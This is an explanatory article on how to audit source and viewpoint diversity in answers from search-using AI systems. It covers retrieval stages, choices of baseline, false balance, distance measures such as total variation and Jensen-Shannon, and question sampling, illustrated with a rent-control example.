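# Measuring source and viewpoint diversity in the answers of search-using AI models

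## What a search-using model does with sources and what an auditor can see

A search-using model is a language model that retrieves documents, usually from the web, and writes an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary results). Older search engines gave users a page of about ten results to choose from, but a search-using model does most of the choosing itself and returns a few paragraphs with some links.

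Audits of source and viewpoint diversity measure how broad that choice is. An auditor asks one or more systems a set of questions, records which sources and opinions appear in the answers, and compares the result with a stated standard. The methods come largely from bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), ecology and economics, older fields with a similar counting problem.

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 1945 US Supreme Court ruling that called for news to reach the public with "as many different facets and colors as is possible". The study compared three models with Google News on 24 topics over a week in May 2025. GPT-4o-Mini listed about 11 distinct outlets per topic, against about 20 for Google News. However, the study asked the models for a bare list of ten articles, and most people don't ask about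 the news that way.

Readers are unlikely to notice a narrow selection of sources because they seldom follow the links. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Google, however, claims in *AI features and your website*, its guide for site owners, that AI Overviews have led people to a greater diversity of websites.

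University groups carry out many of the published audits. Others come from non-profit projects, company researchers, and firms that track how often AI answers cite a given site. These tracking firms have a commercial interest in the subject.

### From question to answer

Take a contested question: does rent control make housing more affordable? One submission of it to one system is a run.

The model may not search at all. Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly from stable knowledge, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*. It might or might not search for a question about rent control, since the economics is decades old but the latest ballot measure is recent. Without a search, the views in the answer come from the model's training and the auditor has no retrieved sources to count. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM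 Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 15.6% of about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models had no recorded page visit.

Google also doesn't show an AI Overview for every query. Huang and colleagues got one for 57.8% of their 11,000 queries, including 84% of business queries and 32% of technology queries. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, got one for 97% of their English queries in summer 2026. The two studies used different queries, so changes at Google may not explain the whole increase.

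If the model does search, it first writes its own queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" and gives the example of a user asking about a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for both the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals, which would return rather different advice. A search for "rent control housing supply" would tend to find economists' arguments against the policy, while "rent control eviction rates" would tend to find tenants' arguments for it. A model that writes only the first query has narrowed the mix of viewpoints before it retrieves any pages.

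The search then returns pages, which are the run's retrieved sources. Google's AI features use its core ranking systems, and a page can appear only if Google has indexed it and can show a snippet of it. Developers can also narrow the pool of pages; OpenAI, for example, lets them allow or block up to 100 domains.

Ranking by relevance can also narrow the range of opinions a model finds, though this effect is less obvious. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers have built retrieval for questions with one correct answer and treat disagreement among pages as noise. They surveyed 36 test sets for such systems and found one that addressed synthesizing opinions. Two more checked whether the retrieved pages covered several perspectives. In one of these, BERDS, retrievers found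 every perspective in only 40% of cases.

The usual remedy, dropping pages that resemble one another, doesn't reliably help either. Two articles on opposite sides of rent control share most of their vocabulary, so a filter based on text similarity may drop one as a duplicate. Agrawal and colleagues labelled documents with the opinions in them before indexing. This brought the mix of sentiment in the retrieved documents 18–48% closer to the mix in the whole collection, which suggests that some of the narrowing results from how the retrieval system is designed. However, their collections were seller forums and hotel reviews, and the results may differ for political argument.

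Some returned pages don't reach the model in full. OpenAI has a setting that controls how much search material the model receives. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code to filter the results for relevance before they enter its context. Such a filter could drop a dissenting page that answers the question less directly.

Finally, the model writes the answer and cites some of the pages, usually fewer than it read. A citation is a link shown to the user as a source, but the cited page may contribute little to the text. Huang and colleagues tested this by splitting answers into single factual statements, about 15 or 16 per answer, and using a language classifier to estimate whether any passage of each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages such as Reddit threads scored 22 percentage points below the average for cited sources, so the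 text drew on a narrower range of sources than the links suggested.

Some of that shortfall may be an artefact of the method, which favours long pages because they have more passages that could match. Most of the apparent penalty on short pages disappeared when the researchers averaged over passages instead of taking the best match. Agrawal and colleagues describe a related failure in which retrieval finds several opinions but the written answer merges them into a false consensus.

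*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) expresses the chance that an answer cites a page as the chance that the page reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then cites it. Suppose a tenants' newspaper is cited in 10% of answers about rent control. The search may have found it every time and the model cited it one time in ten, or the search may have found it one time in five and the model cited it in half of those cases. The first points to a problem in selection and the second largely to a problem in retrieval, but an auditor who sees only the citations cannot tell which occurred.

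### What an outsider can observe

An auditor can use the public interface, which is the page or app that ordinary users see, or the developer interface, through which programmers send questions and receive structured records. The developer records contain more information, but companies differ in what they disclose. The table is based on the companies' documentation as of late 2026, and its Google entry covers the Gemini models.

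| Stage | Public page | OpenAI, developer | Anthropic, developer | Gemini, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Generally hidden | Usually given | Given | Given |
| Retrieved sources | Generally hidden | Full list of addresses on request | Addresses and titles, with the page text encrypted | No list of uncited pages in the documented response |
| Opening or filtering of pages | Generally hidden | Pages opened and searched within, for reasoning models | Results of the filtering code | Not itemised |
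| Citations | Visible links | Linked to places in the answer | Given with the supporting passage | Linked to places in the answer |

The developer interface gives a fuller record, but it may not behave like the product that people use. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues tested two developer versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). The version that always searches gave a median of four links per question, while the one that could choose whether to search gave a median of zero. Results from one version would not have applied to the other, and results from either might not apply to the ChatGPT app.

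Audits of the public page avoid this problem but record less. Li and colleagues ran their queries in an ordinary Chrome browser in Milan and recorded whether a summary appeared, its text and the visible sources. They did not open the extra source panels, so a user who did could have seen more than the audit recorded.

Only the provider holds complete logs, but outsiders sometimes obtain partial ones. Strauss and colleagues obtained partial logs from March and April 2025 from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. In OpenAI's logs, the pages visited matched the pages cited so closely that the researchers suspected the company of trimming the record, and 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from the log. The researchers call for a standard trace of each run, from query through retrieval and reranking to citation, with a fixed identifier for every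 page. OpenAI's present list of sources provides part of this, but an outsider still cannot confirm that the list is complete or tell from it which pages shaped the answer.

Which pages are cited also depends on the system. Tannenbaum, who works for the AI-visibility firm Aiso Boost, put 15 commercial prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on a single day in June 2026. In 85% of the comparisons between two systems on the same prompt, the two cited no page in common. Fifteen prompts about one kind of software are weak evidence for a general claim, but so little overlap is reason enough not to assume that one system represents the others.

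### Source diversity and viewpoint diversity

Source diversity is how many distinct sources an answer or set of answers draws on, how evenly it draws on them, and how much they differ. Auditors usually count sources by domain, such as bbc.com, or by outlet, the publisher behind one or more domains. Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions that an answer or its sources express on a contested question, and the share of each. An auditor records positions by choosing a proposition, here "rent control makes housing more affordable", and noting each text's stance, which is whether it supports the proposition, opposes it or takes no side.

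Three invented answers, each with ten citations, show how far the two can come apart.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Citations per outlet | 1 each | 8 and 2 | 2 each |
| Cited pages in support | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Cited pages opposed | 10 | 5 | 8 |

Answer A has the widest spread of sources but no viewpoint diversity, because all ten outlets argue the same side. Concentration, the degree to which a few sources receive most of the citations, is high in Answer B, where one outlet has eight of the ten. Answer B's cited pages are still split equally between the two positions, but its text may not be balanced, since it might cover all five supporting pages in half a sentence.

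A further property, balance, is how closely the observed mix matches a baseline, the distribution of sources or viewpoints that the auditor has chosen for comparison. The table alone therefore can't show whether an answer is balanced. Against a baseline of equal time for both sides, Answer B is perfectly balanced. If the baseline were the published research, and eight in ten studies opposed the proposition (a made-up figure), Answer C would be balanced and B would overstate the minority view.

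Diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of categories, so ten outlets have more variety than five. Evenness is how equal their shares are. Answers A and C are equally even because each cites all its outlets the same number of times, although A has twice the variety. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. If the ten outlets in Answer A were local papers of one chain reprinting the same agency story, disparity would be close to zero. If they were an economics journal, a landlords' association, a tenants' union and seven other unrelated publishers, variety and evenness would be the same but disparity would be much higher. The three parts apply to viewpoints too. For example, "keep rent control" and "keep it with small changes" are two positions with little disparity between them.

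Real systems can also cite similar numbers of references per answer but differ more in how often they reuse the same sites. In the audit by Li and colleagues, Baidu's Chinese summaries carried about 15 references each and Google's Chinese summaries about 19. Across all the questions, Baidu's references were much more concentrated on a few sites, several of them Baidu's own services, and a count per answer would have missed most of that concentration.

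The same audit found that Baidu and Google gave answers fairly close in meaning to matched questions, while the pooled lists of sites behind those answers overlapped by less than 4%. Kirsten and colleagues found that systems often covered a similar range of topics, even though one system retrieved 4 pages on average and another 14. Neither comparison measured stance, and many of the questions were factual ones on which good answers should agree.

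Whether more sources bring more viewpoints therefore needs testing. Minici and colleagues assume that each outlet typically represents a distinct editorial perspective. Masini and Van Aelst (2017), in *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity*, found some related evidence in Flemish newspapers, where articles on immigration with a wider range of speakers also tended to contain a wider range of views. That result concerns voices within an article, on one subject in one region, so it does not justify counting outlets and reporting the total as viewpoints.

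To audit answers to the rent control question and others like it, the auditor first sets the baseline, so that the results cannot influence the choice of standard. The auditor then chooses the questions and the number of runs, collects the answers, and counts the distinct sources they link to. After that, the auditor scores concentration, disparity, political leaning and viewpoint. Finally, the auditor checks the scores for sampling error and for gaming by publishers or providers, and tests whether a higher score corresponds to a broader answer.

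## Deciding what a balanced mix of sources or views would be

The result of an audit can depend more on the baseline the auditor chooses than on anything the model does. Suppose an auditor records the stance of every page cited in a set of answers about rent control. Half the pages support the claim that rent control makes housing more affordable, 30% oppose it and 20% take no side. The auditor could compare that mix with an equal split among the three stances, with the pages an ordinary search returns, with public opinion or with the views of economists.

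The simplest measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of shares and halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P is the baseline, Q is the observed mix and x runs over the stances. The result lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap), and equals the share of citations that would have to change stance for the mix to match the baseline. The differences from equal thirds are 16.7, 3.3 and 13.3 percentage points. They sum to 33.3, and half of that gives a distance of 0.167. The table repeats the calculation for three other baselines with invented shares.

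| Baseline | For / against / neither | Total variation distance | "For" pages in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.167 | 17 points too many |
| Search pool | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.10 | 10 points too few |
| Public opinion | 40 / 45 / 15 | 0.15 | 10 points too many |
| Expert opinion | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.30 | 30 points too few |

The same answers over-represent the "for" side relative to public opinion and under-represent it relative to expert opinion. Total variation does not show this reversal because it does not measure direction, so the auditor should also report the difference for each stance.

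An auditor who picked the baseline after seeing these figures could also pick the conclusion. A critic of the system could quote 0.30 and its maker 0.10, and both calculations would be correct. To prevent this, the auditor should publish a dated plan before collecting any answers. The plan should list the stances, where the baseline shares come from, the measure of distance and the size of gap that would count as imbalance. If a baseline changes from day to day, as search results do, the auditor can fix the rule for it in advance (which search engine, what query, how many results) and collect it alongside the answers.

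Auditors who don't define diversity early may also end up defining it as whatever is easiest to count. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) describes this risk. The researchers interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and found that ideas of diversity varied greatly even in this small field. They think a standard definition is unlikely to emerge, so each auditor has to choose one and defend it.

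### Candidate baselines

Giving each position an equal share requires no outside data and gives no position an advantage for being popular. This suits disputes in which the auditor has no good grounds for ranking the sides. Some tests of political neutrality in language models apply the same idea by checking whether a model treats each side equally. *Clash of Languages* (2026) pairs a request on the "pro" side of a topic with one on the "con" side, and a judge model checks whether the system refused or hedged more on one side than the other.

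A drawback of equal shares is that they depend on how the auditor divides up the positions. With three stances, opponents of the proposition should get a third of the citations. If the auditor splits opponents into those who would repeal rent control now and those who would phase it out, there are four categories, and opponents should get half. Leaving out the pages that take no side also changes the result. In the example, the remaining pages divide 62.5% to 37.5%, which is 0.125 from an even split.

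*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of to a similar degree, so it doesn't rely on shares of sources or views. People on both sides of 20 political issues rated answers without knowing which model had produced them. Approval was around 0.75 for answers written from the rater's own side and below 0.5 for answers from the opposite side, so the ratings reflect slant. They can also reflect tone and emphasis, which citation counts don't measure. However, a correct answer to a factual question would score lower by this standard if one side disliked it.

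Ordinary search results can serve as a baseline because they show what the user might have seen without the model. Minici and colleagues used Google News this way. But Agrawal and colleagues cite a benchmark, PIR, on which retrieval systems were biased towards documents supporting a stated position, at about 58.5%. A model that matched such results perfectly would have the same bias. Google's own AI features also share its ranking systems, so comparing them with Google's search results partly compares Google with itself.

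The pool of relevant documents is everything the system could have cited. Comparing the cited pages with this pool helps separate the system's choices from the supply of material. If 20% of the available pages oppose the proposition but only 5% of the cited pages do, the system has underrepresented opponents. This method works well for a closed collection, such as the set of seller forums that Agrawal and colleagues could index in full and treat as a sample of sellers' opinions. Nobody can list every relevant page on the open web, so an auditor has to approximate the pool, for instance by merging the results of several search engines and queries. Where a developer interface lists the retrieved sources, the auditor can use them as the pool for the citation stage alone.

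The pool of available sources may itself be lopsided. In *Recommenders with a mission*, a paper on software that selects news articles for each reader, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their metrics do not account for bias in the pool. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2026) add that reordering a uniform set of candidates does little to make it diverse. On rent control, a landlords' association with a press office may publish far more than tenants do, so a model that matched the pool would give landlords more space because they have more resources.

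Some designers want a system's output to differ from the pool it draws on. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a news recommender tested on a Danish dataset in which mentions of political parties were not evenly split, so its developers aimed for a large divergence from the data. Another team could read the same divergence as a failure. A large divergence alone would not prove that D-RDW had succeeded, because a system that made the original imbalance worse could also produce one.

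The case for using public opinion as the standard is that a source used by millions of people should reflect the society they live in. Agrawal and colleagues give this a formal basis. They argue that more evidence on a factual question should narrow the plausible answers towards one, whereas more evidence about opinions should only show more precisely how opinions are divided. A system answering a question about opinions should therefore, in their view, preserve that division.

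Surveys can supply the share for each view, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises checking the sampling frame (the list from which the pollster drew respondents), the question wording, the date and the weighting. The auditor must also decide whose opinion counts, since opinion in a city may split differently from opinion in the country as a whole. Survey categories may also not match those used for web pages, since "neither" could cover both a respondent with no opinion and a page that sets out both sides in detail. Finally, majorities can be wrong about matters of fact.

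Expert opinion is the natural standard for questions with right and wrong answers. An auditor can estimate the share of support for each view from surveys of specialists or reviews of published research, though the two may give different results. The auditor also has to decide who is an expert, which is harder for rent control than for atmospheric physics. Housing economists may know a good deal about how rent control affects rents, but that gives them no special authority on whom it should benefit.

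A floor for minority views sets a minimum share instead of exact shares. It might require every position with recognised support to receive at least 10% of the citations, a requirement the answers in the example would meet. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes two ratios that an auditor could use with such a rule. Coverage is the share of positions on a reference list that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of positions in the answer that appear on the list. Suppose the list has five positions on rent control and the answer gives four, three of which are on the list. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Without the validity ratio, a model could raise its coverage by including every claim it found, even baseless ones.

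Whoever writes the list of positions has a lot of influence over the result, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out. An answer can also include a position without representing it well. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark called OP-Bench to try to measure this difference. It has 60 questions, each with free-text opinions from users grouped into clusters. A judge model estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well an answer would represent each user, and the benchmark averages the estimates within each cluster.

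Requiring answers to cover a minimum range of viewpoints can conflict with other standards, such as political neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between viewpoint coverage and political neutrality. An answer that sets out many positions in full may look less neutral than a cautious one that says little.

### False balance

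False balance means giving equal time and weight to unequal arguments. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists it alongside the opposite error, false consensus, which is presenting a partisan view as universally accepted without evidence. A diversity measure with the wrong baseline can reward either error. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), false balance often begins with a journalist's wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit to sow doubt and delay political action.

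The best-known evidence concerns climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. Of 340 articles on the causes of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35.29% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which they considered closest to the science. They called the pattern informational bias, a distortion that arises from professional routines rather than a journalist's politics.

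The study also covered 367 articles about what to do, and 78.20% of them gave similar attention to responses ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The researchers counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists had agreed that immediate and mandatory action was needed.

John Fleck objected to that step in *boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on his blog Inkstain. He argued that the study had failed to separate what science finds from what society ought to do about it. Fleck noted that Maxwell Boykoff had since drawn this distinction himself, when commenting on a 2007 debate between Republican presidential candidates. The moderator had asked whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff said there was clear scientific consensus on the human contribution, while the seriousness of the threat was a judgement worth debating.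 (Seriousness is arguably a mixture, since it depends on both forecasts of damage and how much people care about it.) If Fleck is right, only the 52.65% figure is still evidence of false balance, not the 78.20% figure.

Newspapers have changed since then. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspapers or newspaper groups in five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (6%) were falsely balanced and 113 (4%) disputed or minimised the human role.

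The New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both studies, and in the later one only 6.9% and 3.9% of their articles, respectively, were falsely balanced. That is a large fall, although the comparison is not exact. The 2021 study included letters and editorials, which the 2004 study left out, and it counted as accurate articles that simply assumed a human cause, such as a report on a proposed cap-and-trade law. Individual papers also differed from the average, with 97.4% of articles accurate in the Toronto Star but only 70.8% in Canada's National Post.

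McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to stop making blanket claims about false balance in climate coverage. They also cite research suggesting that the argument has moved from denying the science towards undermining particular climate policies. An audit with questions only about the causes of warming would miss much of the current debate.

There is less evidence on whether language models fall into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none of them shifted towards it. One, a Llama model, became more insistent, and its score for language asserting a consensus rose from 0.066 to 0.185. The test measured wording, so it doesn't show which sources a search-using model would pick for a sceptical user.

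An auditor can reduce the risk of both errors by splitting up compound questions before choosing a baseline. "Is rent control a good policy?" combines an empirical question about whether rent control reduces the building of new homes with a dispute about how far a city should favor existing tenants over people still looking for a home. Expert opinion is a reasonable baseline for the empirical question. For the dispute about values, equal shares or public opinion, perhaps with a minimum share for each view, would be easier to defend.

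On an empirical question with strong evidence, even a small share of dissenting sources can overrepresent dissent. McAllister and colleagues cite studies in which 97% of relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. If one in ten citations dissented, that would be about three times the dissenters' share among experts. An answer with ten links can't match a 97% baseline exactly, so the auditor needs to pool many answers.

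Where research is divided, the expert baseline will be divided too, and the auditor should not treat it as a consensus. Empirical and value questions will sometimes be hard to separate. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even a query about shipping rates for small parcels can return sellers' complaints about the rates alongside the official price list. The auditor should report results for the two kinds of question separately, because in a single average, good scores on value questions could hide false balance on empirical ones.

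### Democratic models and the metrics derived from them

People disagree about baselines partly because they disagree about what the media are for. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) sets out four models of democracy, each of which implies a different role for a recommender. Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned these into metrics in 2020, and *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) revised the mathematics. The table summarises the targets in the revised version.

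| Model | Purpose of the recommender | Baseline for viewpoints | Other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people pursue their own interests | None | Topics and difficulty suited to the user; users may see different stories |
| Participatory | Equip citizens to take an active part in society | Prevailing shares | Common stories at a suitable difficulty; moderate emotion; some minority voices |
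| Deliberative | Support rational debate | Equal shares | Common stories; neutral tone |
| Critical | Challenge the status quo | Inverse of prevailing shares | Strong emotion; many minority voices |

The participatory and deliberative baselines correspond to an older contrast in media research, which *Diversity of What?* by Vrijenhoek and colleagues describes as "reflection" against "openness". The critical model goes further than a minority floor because it would give the least common views the most space. One way to invert the search pool in the example is to take the reciprocal of each share and rescale the results to total 100%. This turns 60/20/20 into about 14/43/43. The observed answers are 0.357 from this baseline, further than from any other.

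The table has no row for expert opinion. The models concern the opinions that citizens meet in public debate, which is a reason not to use them for questions such as whether humans are warming the planet. They are also only some of the models in the literature. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theory and neglects agonism, a tradition that treats lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy.

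Five metrics follow from the models:

- Calibration compares the topics or reading difficulty of the selected articles with the user's reading history. For a search-using model, it matters mainly if the system remembers earlier conversations.
- Fragmentation measures how far different users receive different stories. An auditor could adapt it by putting the same question through several accounts.
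- Activation compares the emotional strength of the selection with that of the pool, whether the emotion is positive or negative.
- Representation compares the shares of viewpoints in the selection with the chosen baseline, as the rent control example does.
- Alternative voices compares how often people from minority groups appear in the selection and in the pool.

The original metrics had different scales, and some were easy to misread. Alternative voices was a ratio. If people from minority groups account for 20 of 100 mentions in the pool and 3 of 30 in the answers, the ratio is (3/20) ÷ (27/80), or 0.44. A value below 1 means that the answers under-represent them, although the 2020 paper's explanation of its formula has this the wrong way round. *RADio* expresses all five metrics as divergences between 0 and 1 and can give extra weight to items near the top of a list. A high score means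 a large difference from the comparison group, and whether that is good or bad depends on the model of democracy.

The formulas are easier to adopt than the categories they need. To measure alternative voices in a collection of American news, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a named person as a minority voice if their software could not link the person to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include an obscure local official from the majority population and exclude a famous member of a minority. To measure representation, they counted mentions of politicians and parties, which shows who is in an article but not necessarily which view it favours.

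*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) applies the same metrics to frames, the angles from which articles approach a subject, such as economics or morality. Two articles against rent control may have different frames if one is about investment and the other about property rights. The classifier used to label frames was right for 67% of articles in its main test set and 53% in a set of Portuguese news, and these errors carry over into any distance an auditor calculates from the labels.

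### Other measures of distance

The 2020 metrics for calibration and representation use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the ratios of shares and not the differences between them:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

With the expert baseline as P and the observed answers as Q, the three terms are 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5), 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2). They come to 0.542, −0.158 and −0.100, which sum to 0.284. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.336, so an auditor needs to state which one was P.

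Kullback-Leibler divergence also becomes infinite when a stance in the baseline is missing from the answers, which could easily happen in a short answer. Vrijenhoek and colleagues avoid this by blending a small fraction, α, of each distribution into the other, but the score then depends on α. If the answers were 60% for, 40% against and 0% neither, their divergence from a baseline of equal thirds would be about 2.95 with α at 0.001 and about 1.82 with α at 0.01.

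*RADio* prefers the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

This measure is symmetric, stays finite when a stance is missing, and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. *RADio* reports its square root, which is a distance in the mathematical sense. For the 60/40/0 answers, the square root is 0.44 without any blending.

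None of these three measures accounts for some positions being closer together than others. Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the stances lie on a line in the order for, neither, against, with one step between neighbours. Moving a tenth of the citations from "for" to "neither" gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them to "against" gives 0.2. The table shows all four measures for the original 50/30/20 answers.

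| Baseline | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon (square root) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search pool | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.20 |
| Public opinion | 0.15 | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| Equal thirds | 0.167 | 0.101 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Expert opinion | 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.50 |

The answers are closer to public opinion than to equal thirds under total variation, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon. Wasserstein reverses that order, because matching the public split means moving citations all the way from "for" to "against". Total variation is the easiest to explain to a general reader and, unlike Wasserstein, requires no assumption about how far apart the stances are. The even spacing used here for Wasserstein is open to question, because a page that takes no side and only recounts the history of rent control is not necessarily halfway between the two camps.

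## Choosing the questions and the number of runs

An audit score is an average over questions, so it applies only to the kinds of questions the auditor asked. The auditor therefore starts by defining a population of questions by who asks them, their subject and language, and where, when and through which product they are asked. For an audit on rent control, the population might be the questions about housing policy that adults in American cities asked ChatGPT in the last three months of 2026. Only OpenAI has a list of those questions, so an outside auditor has to sample from a substitute set.

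### Where the questions come from

Logs of real conversations are the closest substitute, because they preserve the way people write. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for requests for shopping advice. A language model flagged 3,432 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 2,528 of the 2,839 they labelled. Nobody checked the conversations the model had passed over, and the people in these logs are unusually interested in technology. The researchers therefore used the logs for realistic wording and did not try to estimate how common such requests are.

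A log may also contain little on the subject of the audit. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used software to sort a pool of queries into 76 topics and read five queries from each. Eight topics, with 1,325 queries, concerned politics or health. They also looked for environmental questions but found only requests for the weather. Another possible source of questions is the logs of Search Arena, where people compare answers from search-using models.

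Starting from a list of controversial issues ensures that the questions cover them. Kirsten and colleagues took political topics from the news site AllSides, typed each into Google and collected ten questions from its "People Also Ask" box. These questions are naturally worded, but Google chooses which ones to show, which is a problem if Google is also being audited. They dropped some topics, including criminal justice, as too broad or ambiguous. An auditor should write such exclusions into the plan, since they can remove the most contested subjects.

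*IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues with 3,916 request templates, both drawn from five sets of real conversations. Each issue is worded in three ways, which makes about 2.5 million prompts. The prompts are requests for writing help and don't test search, but an auditor could build search questions by the same method.

Debate questions, such as "Should cities cap rents?", pose a clear proposition, so an answer's stance is easier to record. They also invite a yes-or-no answer, and people may rarely phrase their own searches that way.

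Researchers can use language models to write questions with little effort and to a fixed pattern. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) took 11 topics from the Manifesto Project, a scheme that political scientists use to classify party programmes. Every party in the study had a position on each topic. Three language models turned the topics into 33 question templates, which gave 165 questions when applied to five American parties. Taking the topics from an existing scheme limits the models' influence over the topics but not over the wording.

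In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) had ChatGPT write 200 questions each on bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear. He kept duplicates, which made up 24% of the multivitamin questions, reasoning that popular questions recur in real use. He acknowledges that ChatGPT may associate a subject with particular sources and write its questions accordingly.

Questions that researchers invent can also make a system look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, 50 times each for two countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was about 0.13 higher for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from real conversations, after adjusting for topic, language and other features.

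An auditor can also combine several of these sources. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) assembled 11,500 queries in nine groups, including 5,000 real search queries, 1,000 debate questions, 1,000 requests for explanations from a Reddit forum and 2,000 queries that Gemini wrote or rephrased. Google showed an AI Overview for 65.6% of all the queries, but for 94.6% of the Reddit questions and 17.4% of the shopping keywords. The overall figure therefore depends on how many queries the researchers put in each group. An auditor who mixes sources should report each group separately or weight the groups by their estimated share of real use.

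### Wording, language and place

The question "Why does rent control backfire?" assumes that it does, and a model that searches for those words will tend to find critics of the policy. An auditor can measure this effect by asking about the same issue in several ways. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) tested three news search engines with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a neutral query on each of 57 topics from the debate site ProCon.org. The same design would work for search-using models. The auditor should base the main score on the neutral questions and report results for the loaded ones separately, as a test of whether the system follows the user's slant.

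An auditor should compare the difference in sources between a loaded and a neutral question with the difference between two neutral versions, because trivial changes in wording also change the sources. Grossman's team made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as adding a question mark or turning "what is" into "what's". They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of a list. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 between two runs of an identical query and 0.49 between the original and edited queries. The score fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary Google results, and only from 0.52 to 0.50 for Gemini.

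Translated questions can miss debates that are specific to one country. A German worried about rents might ask about the *Mietpreisbremse*, a cap on rents in new leases, which a translation of an American question about rents would not mention. Li and colleagues, who ran matched Chinese and English queries on Google, suggest that later audits collect queries independently in each language.

The user's location can determine whether a search returns an AI answer to audit. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, submitted the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, simulating users in 243 countries. In 2025, AI Overviews appeared for 55–70% of queries in most countries that had them, but for only 7.4% in Iceland and none in France.

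Within a country, location may matter less. In a sample of 100 queries, Grossman's team found almost as much overlap between AI Overviews for Texas and New Jersey as between two runs in one place. Switching between phone and desktop made a larger difference. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that moving from Germany to the United States changed answers little on average, but noticeably for about one question in six on at least one system. Rent control depends on local law, so it could well be one of the exceptions.

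The date of an audit matters because providers change their policies. Google showed an AI Overview for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and for 66% of the same queries a year later, so the change came from Google's side. An auditor should collect all the answers within a few days, record the dates and repeat the audit before claiming that the results still hold.

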